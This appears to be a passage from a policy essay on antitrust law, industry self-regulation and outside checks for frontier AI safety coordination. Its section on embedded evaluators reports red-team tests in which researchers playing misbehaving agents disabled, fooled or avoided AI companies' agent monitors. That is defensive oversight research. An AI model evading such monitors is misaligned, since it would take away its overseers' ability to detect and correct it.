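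Although the Commission objected to other things the German companies had done together, it saw no problem with their common design for the AdBlue filler neck or their joint work on dosing software. An AI equivalent might be a common format for reporting accidents.

A simple example shows why rivals might agree to do less. Suppose a cleaner engine costs a carmaker $5 million and raises its profit by $8 million before that cost, with $6 million of the increase coming from customers it takes from its only rival. Whatever its rival does, each company earns $3 million more by investing than by not investing. But if both invest, each gains $8 million, loses $6 million to the other and spends $5 million, which leaves it $3 million worse off than if neither had invested. Both companies would avoid that loss by agreeing not to invest, but the air would be dirtier.

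In *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?*, Schinkel and Spiegel (2017) model two companies whose customers value sustainability. The companies first decide how much to invest in making their products more sustainable, then choose their output or prices. If they coordinate their investments, they invest less and customers are worse off, for the reason in the example. If they coordinate only their output or prices, they invest more, because each extra customer is more profitable. Customers may even gain overall, as long as the two products are close substitutes and sustainability is cheap enough. In this model, officials who allow agreements on sustainability but not on prices would be allowing the harmful ones.

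The result depends on customers caring about what the companies invest in, so it applies well to reducing a chatbot's mistakes but much less to protecting against a disaster that would mainly hurt people who aren't customers. Courts would need to know which kind of safety an agreement covered, and many AI standards cover both.

A Dutch case shows that competition can sometimes achieve more than a promise that rivals make together. In 2013, Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned to replace all ordinary chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow", which would grow more slowly and have a little more space. The Dutch competition authority surveyed consumers and estimated that the changes were worth 82 cents per kilogram to them but would cost €1.46, a net loss of 64 cents. It concluded in 2015 that the plan broke competition law. By 2020, it had found that the chickens sold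 in Dutch supermarkets were raised in better conditions than the plan would have required, because supermarkets had raised their standards separately.

That comparison is harder to make for an AI pause. In the earlier example, each subscriber lost $12 over six months. If a disaster would cost each subscriber $10,000, the pause would have to reduce its probability by more than 0.12 percentage points to be worth the delay. Nobody can reliably measure such a small change in risk. An American court might not attempt the comparison, because *Professional Engineers* discourages judges from weighing safety against competition at all.

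European law leaves more room for such a comparison. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union permits an agreement that improves products or technology if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and some competition remains. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add an informal safe harbor for sustainability standards. To qualify, a standard must be voluntary and open to any interested competitor, and members must be free to go further than it requires. Members can't exchange sensitive information unnecessarily, and outsiders must have fair access to the results. The standard must also leave prices and quality largely unchanged, or its members' combined market share must be no more than 20 percent.

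The guidelines were not written with AI safety in mind, but a shared testing method could meet most of these conditions. A pause by all the frontier firms probably couldn't, because it would suspend much of the competition between them and together they have far more than a fifth of the market. Since these companies sell in Europe, an American exemption alone wouldn't make a joint pause legal everywhere.

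### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown came on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for such a slowdown. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

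The subscribers don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, which is consistent with the Supreme Court's protection of joint lobbying. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint also doesn't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. It wouldn't need to, because the companies' reasons wouldn't matter in a per se case.

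The subscribers' complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the favorable replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They want triple damages and an order to stop the coordination.

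The plaintiffs also use the companies' caution against them. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and cite Altman's decision not to wait for a waiver as evidence of intent. If a court accepted the first argument, companies might stop asking the government whether their plans were legal. The second argument is more reasonable, since a company that knows about a legal risk and goes ahead anyway has less excuse.

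The weakest part of the case is probably the agreement itself. Altman and the others publicly supported slowing down, but their statements didn't cover by how much, for how long or what each company had to do, as an agreement normally would. The talks Lehane described might have been about testing methods, which would carry much less legal risk. The link to SpaceXAI is especially weak because Lehane didn't name it as part of those talks.

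Harm is also hard to prove. The subscribers sued within a week, before a slowdown could have much affected what they were paying for. To calculate damages, they would have to estimate how good Claude or Grok would have become without the agreement. If a model arrived late, its developer could say it had delayed the model for its own reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done.

When news organizations reported the suit in September, the companies hadn't yet responded and no court had tested its claims. Defendants in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint, and *Twombly* would then be the subscribers' main obstacle. Lehane's statement lets the subscribers point to more than parallel behavior. If the judge let the case proceed, they could demand the companies' emails and meeting notes, which would show far more about what the companies had agreed.

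### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing could give AI companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani quotes him. Altman welcomed consistent federal safety rules but said OpenAI didn't need an exemption or new legislation to begin.

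Amodei and Altman may both have been right. Companies can compare safety tests under existing law if they are careful, but they would take a serious risk by agreeing to stop training. A waiver that covered only their conversations wouldn't remove that risk, because the pause itself would still restrict what they sell. Federal agencies can promise not to sue, but they can't cancel the Sherman Act, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

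The Trump administration was hostile to the idea. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson said this was a personal view and that Trump would set AI policy. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That exemption goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

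According to Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies earlier that year while working on the annual defense bill.

### Ways to make cooperation legal

The companies and the government have several other options, and most stop short of a full exemption.

| Option | Who has to act | Could it allow an agreed pause? | Could customers still sue? |
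|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | They could explain when the rule of reason should apply | Yes |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, if companies ask | Possibly, for one specific plan | Yes |
| Standard-setting body | Companies and outside experts | No, but it could set common tests | Yes |
| Defense Production Act agreement | President and Justice Department | Possibly, if national defense requires it | Yes, but the companies would have a defense |
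| Narrow exemption | Congress | Yes, if Congress includes it | Not over conduct it covers |
| Compulsory pause | Congress | There would be no need for an agreement | Probably not successfully |

Guidance may be the quickest option. The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on cooperation between competitors but withdrew them as outdated in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to new guidelines than to an exemption. Felstead reported in June 2026 that the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into the subject and that several people had asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The old guidelines mainly reassured companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, so restoring them unchanged wouldn't help the frontier firms much.

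A company that wants a more specific answer can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. In July 2020 the department approved a plan by Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about their capacity to make Covid-19 antibody treatments, but not about prices. That plan was meant to increase supply, while a pause would reduce it. A letter also doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits, and the department can change its mind.

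Standard-setting bodies can develop common tests with outside experts, which makes it harder for the largest companies to design the tests for their own benefit. A 2004 law limits damages against such bodies if they notify the government, but not against the companies that take part. An older law does protect companies that do joint research. It guarantees that courts will judge the research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the companies register the project. However, Felstead notes that it excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that clearly reduce a specific danger, under a public process with a time limit and regular review.

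The Defense Production Act lets the president allow competitors to make voluntary agreements that national defense requires, under government supervision, and gives them a legal defense if someone sues them for following one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defense, so the government might be able to justify an agreement on AI that can hack into power grids. But the government normally uses the act to increase production, and the current administration would have to support the agreement.

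Congress could also copy a 2015 law that allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks without violating antitrust law. Felstead thinks the law's wording may already cover some AI safety research. A similar exemption would help AI companies share warnings and test results, but it wouldn't cover an agreement to stop training.

Antitrust experts seem to prefer options short of a formal exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked a panel about AI companies that coordinate a slowdown and published the answers anonymously. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another didn't want agencies weighing safety against competition, partly because of *Professional Engineers*. The panel isn't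 a representative survey. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* similarly argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

A compulsory pause would solve the antitrust problem most completely, because the companies would only be obeying the law. Amodei moved toward this approach in his November legislative proposals. A law could also cover outsiders that sell in the United States, whereas an exemption would only let the frontier firms restrain themselves.

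### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the frontier firms want an exemption mainly for their own benefit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Ferguson charges that new regulations would keep smaller rivals out while the exemption let the large companies stop competing with one another. Karpf points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public.

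A pause could raise the leaders' profits even if they didn't intend it to. Suppose four companies each plan to spend $2 billion on a training run, mainly to keep up with the other three. If they all skip it, they save $8 billion in total and stay in the same order, while their customers wait longer for better models. A cartel would want this kind of saving, but the companies could also sincerely believe in the safety reasons for pausing.

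But a pause alone is a poor way to protect the frontier firms from outsiders, who could use the time to catch up. The charge is much stronger if the firms also get rules that slow outsiders down. Such rules might still be necessary, because an outsider's model could be just as dangerous. But they should apply to models with dangerous abilities, not to companies just because they are new or small.

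Felstead also opposes a general exemption and argues for a narrow one, with conditions that prevent companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. For a pause, these might require a specific danger to trigger it, a government official at every meeting, and published minutes. The exemption could forbid any discussion of prices, let new companies join on equal terms, and end after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

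An expiry date matters because industries tend to defend their exemptions. Trucking companies kept theirs for more than 30 years. Universities got a narrower exemption after the financial aid case. From 1994 until it expired in 2022, Congress allowed them to agree on how to calculate aid, provided that they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. Former students sued 16 universities in 2022, and later a 17th, claiming that some had favored wealthy applicants and so lost their protection. Twelve of the universities have settled for a total of about $320 million without admitting wrongdoing. Attaching a condition to an exemption gives outsiders a reason to check whether companies are keeping the promise that earned it.

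## Outside checks that make a promise credible

Even with an antitrust exemption, each frontier firm would have to decide whether to believe the others. Someone outside the industry can help by noticing a broken promise sooner, punishing the company that broke it, and holding competitors to the same rule even if they never made the promise.

The speed of detection matters because, as in the earlier example, a promise that survives five quarters of undetected cheating may not survive six. Rivals can't easily inspect each other's unreleased models without antitrust trouble, but an outside inspector could examine a company's models and tell its rivals only whether it had kept its promise. The inspector could also clear an innocent company, so that the others didn't drop a safety standard over a false alarm.

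The penalty has to be larger if inspectors often miss cheating. If a company gains *G* by breaking a promise and inspectors catch it with probability *q*, the penalty must be at least *G*/*q* to deter it. In the first safety example, a firm that broke the standard alone gained $1 billion a year. If inspectors caught half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be at least $2 billion, far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

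A rule that covers outsiders lets the frontier firms recover the cost of their promise, because customers then pay for it whichever model they choose. In the earlier software example, the promise cost the frontier firm $1 a job, and the firm lost 50 cents a job once a better open-weight model had pushed its price down to $9. If a law imposes the same $1 on the open-weight model's supplier, that supplier has to charge $7 instead of $6, and the frontier firm can charge $10 and earn 50 cents.

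### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Polls found that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded with Responsible Care, a program that required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't say by how much, and each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the program's first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

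In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies to find out whether the program reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what each facility would normally emit, given its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

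Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, but so were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. The standard deviation between companies was 0.8 points, so the gap over six years would be about a third of a standard deviation. In a separate comparison of total emissions, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rose by less than 2.

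The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in relative improvement between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant. But that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or already made the easiest cuts. The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, so pollution was falling with or without membership.

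King and Lenox suggest that membership may have worked as a "smoke screen". A careless company could point to the same program as a careful one, and people outside the industry couldn't easily tell the two apart. AI companies could use the White House accord the same way, since it calls for strong controls but sets no level of safety that they must reach.

The chemical industry later tightened the program, and by 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security program that third parties had to verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programs often use outside inspectors and rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

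### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear utilities had a similar problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Customers could get electricity from other sources, so another accident might close every nuclear plant in the country. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known history of INPO, takes its title from a utility executive's remark that each company was a hostage of all the others.

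After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO's methods as a model for oil companies. About 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. Some were INPO's own staff, and others were on loan from utilities that didn't own the plant. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the site and up to two more on their report. INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to shut it down.

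Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. One chief executive whom Rees interviewed called this "management by embarrassment" and said that nobody wanted to look like a poor performer among his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also charged less to insure plants with good grades, and its board would probably have considered dropping a utility that left INPO.

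The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal regulator, could close a plant if embarrassing its managers didn't work. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were sleeping on the job. The managers resisted, even after INPO's president wrote to the utility's chief executive. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts condemned the utility's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

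The inspectors were more candid when fewer people read their reports. Rees found that INPO's early reports, which went to the whole industry, were tactful because utility executives worried about the consequences of blunt criticism. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said that discussions became more open. But the public learned less. In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), GAO, Congress's auditor, found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC hadn't issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

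American nuclear plants produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91 percent in 2010, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012) names INPO as a major reason for these improvements, along with mergers that left fewer operators, changes at the NRC, and new ways of paying utilities that rewarded reliable plants. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so its members can't be compared with non-members, as Responsible Care's members could be. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) blamed both the industry and the NRC, the regulator behind INPO, for letting major safety problems persist.

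| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Each company assessed itself | INPO staff and experts from other utilities |
| Who saw the results | The trade association | The plant's owner, with grades shown to all the chief executives |
| Main penalty | Peer pressure, with expulsion possible in theory | Embarrassment, higher premiums and, through the NRC, a shutdown |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, because most utilities had regulated prices |

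The last row may matter as much as the inspections. A utility whose prices were regulated gained little from cutting corners and had few secrets to protect from other utilities. Taylor and Wolak warn that this changes when a nuclear plant sells electricity at market prices. At a running cost of $15 per megawatt-hour and a price of $55, a 1,000-megawatt plant makes $40,000 an hour. When Texas prices reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, such a plant could have made almost $3 million an hour, which might tempt its owner to postpone a safety shutdown. An AI company that finds a problem just before a major release faces a similar temptation.

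The oil spill commission had related doubts about copying INPO. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear utilities do, and they worry that inspectors will reveal it to competitors. The commission also didn't want the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, to run the inspections, because the institute also lobbied against regulation. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". Inspectors of AI companies should likewise be independent of any group that lobbies for those companies.

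### When the threat of regulation fades

Companies may restrain themselves to prevent a stricter law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this as a choice by people who would benefit from regulation but have to spend time and money campaigning for it. If companies do enough voluntarily, a campaign is no longer worth the trouble.

As a simplified example, suppose a strict safety law would be worth $10 billion to the public, and a campaign for it would cost $2 billion and have a 50 percent chance of success. If the companies do nothing, the campaign's expected benefit is $5 billion, well above its cost. If they voluntarily take precautions worth $6 billion to the public, the law would add only $4 billion, and the campaign's expected benefit falls to $2 billion. That only equals its cost, so the campaigners no longer gain by going ahead.

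The public gets $6 billion without a campaign, compared with an expected $3 billion after paying for one, and the companies avoid the strict law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett similarly find that both sides benefit under some conditions. They also used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut toxic emissions more in American states where these groups had more members.

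But if the campaign's chance of success falls from 50 percent to 25, the companies can deter it with precautions worth only $2 billion, and at 20 percent they need none. A factory will probably keep a pollution filter it has already installed. An AI company, however, can move computing power from safety testing to a new model within days, so its restraint could weaken almost as quickly as the threat does.

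President Trump still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the White House accord, which may help explain why it committed them to so little. The prospect of legislation doesn't explain everything they did, since OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training without any law requiring it. Heading off regulation is also a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that does nothing still benefits if its rivals' precautions prevent a law.

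### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic's embedded evaluators had started work by November 2026, according to Amodei. They have roughly the same access as employees, so they can look for problems that nobody mentioned, whereas an ordinary auditor may see only the documents a company chooses to hand over.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already tried something similar. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. The researcher played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current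 models to defeat the monitors.

Other companies have followed in part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their own companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI, which had promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, later gave two outside researchers deep access to its monitoring system for three weeks. These arranged visits are useful, but they don't give evaluators a permanent place inside the company. The White House accord commits all six signatories to outside audits, but it doesn't clearly require them to give auditors the access an employee would have.

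Anthropic also publishes long reports on the risks from its models. The August 2026 report has 186 pages and covers misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to the online post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Outside reviewers can check such a report against evidence the public can't see. METR (2026) did this for part of an earlier Anthropic report, then published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report.

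### What METR could verify

In October 2026 METR published reviews of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

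The OpenAI review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported on the three-week test by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, but it has since said that it monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

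An outsider with good access can tell whether a company is monitoring a training run, and the company may fix a gap that the outsider finds. It is much harder to tell whether a model is safe. A shared promise would therefore be easier to verify if it specified actions, such as monitoring every training run, than if it required each company to keep the risk of catastrophe low.

The reviews also took time to reach rivals. METR described OpenAI's monitoring as of July 21 and published its findings 93 days later, on October 22. OpenAI could start fixing the gaps before publication, but a competitor relying on the public report might have had information that was three months old. An evaluator could shorten this delay by quickly telling the other companies whether a firm was keeping a specific promise and giving the details later.

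Companies also decide whether to give METR access and how much its researchers may see. INPO's inspectors depended on the industry too, but a utility that shut them out had to deal with its insurer and the NRC. An AI company that ended METR's access would mainly risk bad publicity.

### Existing laws and Amodei's proposal

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which could speed up detection because employees may know about a secret model months before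 outsiders do.

Amodei supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, which he describes as transparency laws. In his essay on AI policy, he argues that the dangers have since become clear enough to justify stricter rules, similar to those for aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. The government could then block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Either a public agency or private inspectors authorized by the government could do the testing.

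Amodei's November outline goes further and would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators at frontier companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on its successor. It would disrupt a company less than a complete pause of the same length, because other work could continue. The outline's fifth and last principle is to control the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

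| Check | Could it reveal a breach sooner? | Main penalty | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators in 2026 | Yes, where the company gives them access | Bad publicity | Companies that volunteer |
| White House accord | Possibly, but the auditor reports to the company's board | None specified | Six signatories |
| SB 53 | Yes, for incidents and some broken promises | Up to $1 million per violation | Frontier developers subject to California law |
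| Amodei's outline | Yes, through audits and embedded evaluators | The government could block training | Frontier developers subject to American law |

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and people harmed by AI to be able to sue even if the company obeyed the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's current safety practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that required every company to match Anthropic would still leave too much risk.

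### The case against regulation

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks Amodei's approach would help Anthropic at everyone else's expense. In Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Sacks compares the proposed regulator to a department of motor vehicles, where AI models would wait in long queues for approval. He expects such a regulator to hold America back while China avoids the same constraints, and argues that AI is too powerful to centralize. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks also called the November outline "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its leading companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

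Fixed costs make it reasonable to worry that required audits would favor large companies. Suppose every developer had to spend $50 million a year on audits. That would be about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $40 billion in sales, but 5 percent for one with $1 billion. The smaller company might have to raise its prices or leave the market, and the larger one could then charge more.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has tried to support rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of these rules exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, so regulation doesn't always destroy competition. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant takes far less money than starting a frontier AI company. A revenue exemption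 would also let a small developer skip precautions that its larger competitors had to pay for, so the rules would no longer impose the same costs on everyone. Rules based on a model's abilities would avoid this problem, and the government could subsidize testing for small companies.

### Where a law still fails

Congress can require foreign companies to follow American rules when they sell AI in the United States, and can apply the same rules to American cloud companies that run Moonshot's models. Sacks's objection about China is therefore weaker against safety tests, which a Chinese model would also have to pass to enter the American market. It is stronger against limits on training, because American inspectors can't enter a Chinese data center or recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. If a 90-day wait at home stopped American progress while foreign companies kept going,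 it would use up almost all of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured.

Amodei would use export controls on advanced chips to slow Chinese developers and also seek a safety agreement with China. In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step toward cooperation. A hotline could help contain an accident, but neither country could use it to verify how fast the other is training new models.

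Even a law that covers every important company does little if nobody enforces it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program meant to fill a gap in financial regulation. The SEC ended the program in 2008, after Bear Stearns and other banks had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices. The government also struggles to hire inspectors who know as much as the companies they inspect. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) addressed this problem by matching industry salaries and borrowing experts from utilities, but critics questioned its independence because the companies funded it.

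Companies can also capture a regulator to make it lenient. Taylor and Wolak describe how the mortgage company Fannie Mae found jobs for officials' friends and relatives, paid economists to argue that it posed little risk to taxpayers, and persuaded officials to have critical reports rewritten. Its regulator let it take on risks that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. An AI regulator would be vulnerable to similar pressure, especially if the government owned a stake in the companies or depended on them for military technology.

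Officials could also misuse their authority by blocking a model to punish a company they disliked. In his policy essay, Amodei calls for safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, which seems sensible after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. One safeguard would be to let a company appeal quickly to a court while the disputed model stays off the market.

Lawsuits can give companies another reason to be careful when a regulator is weak, because the victims of an accident don't need an official's permission to sue. Mowshowitz thinks this threat is vital but isn't enough on its own. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a disaster that causes $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.
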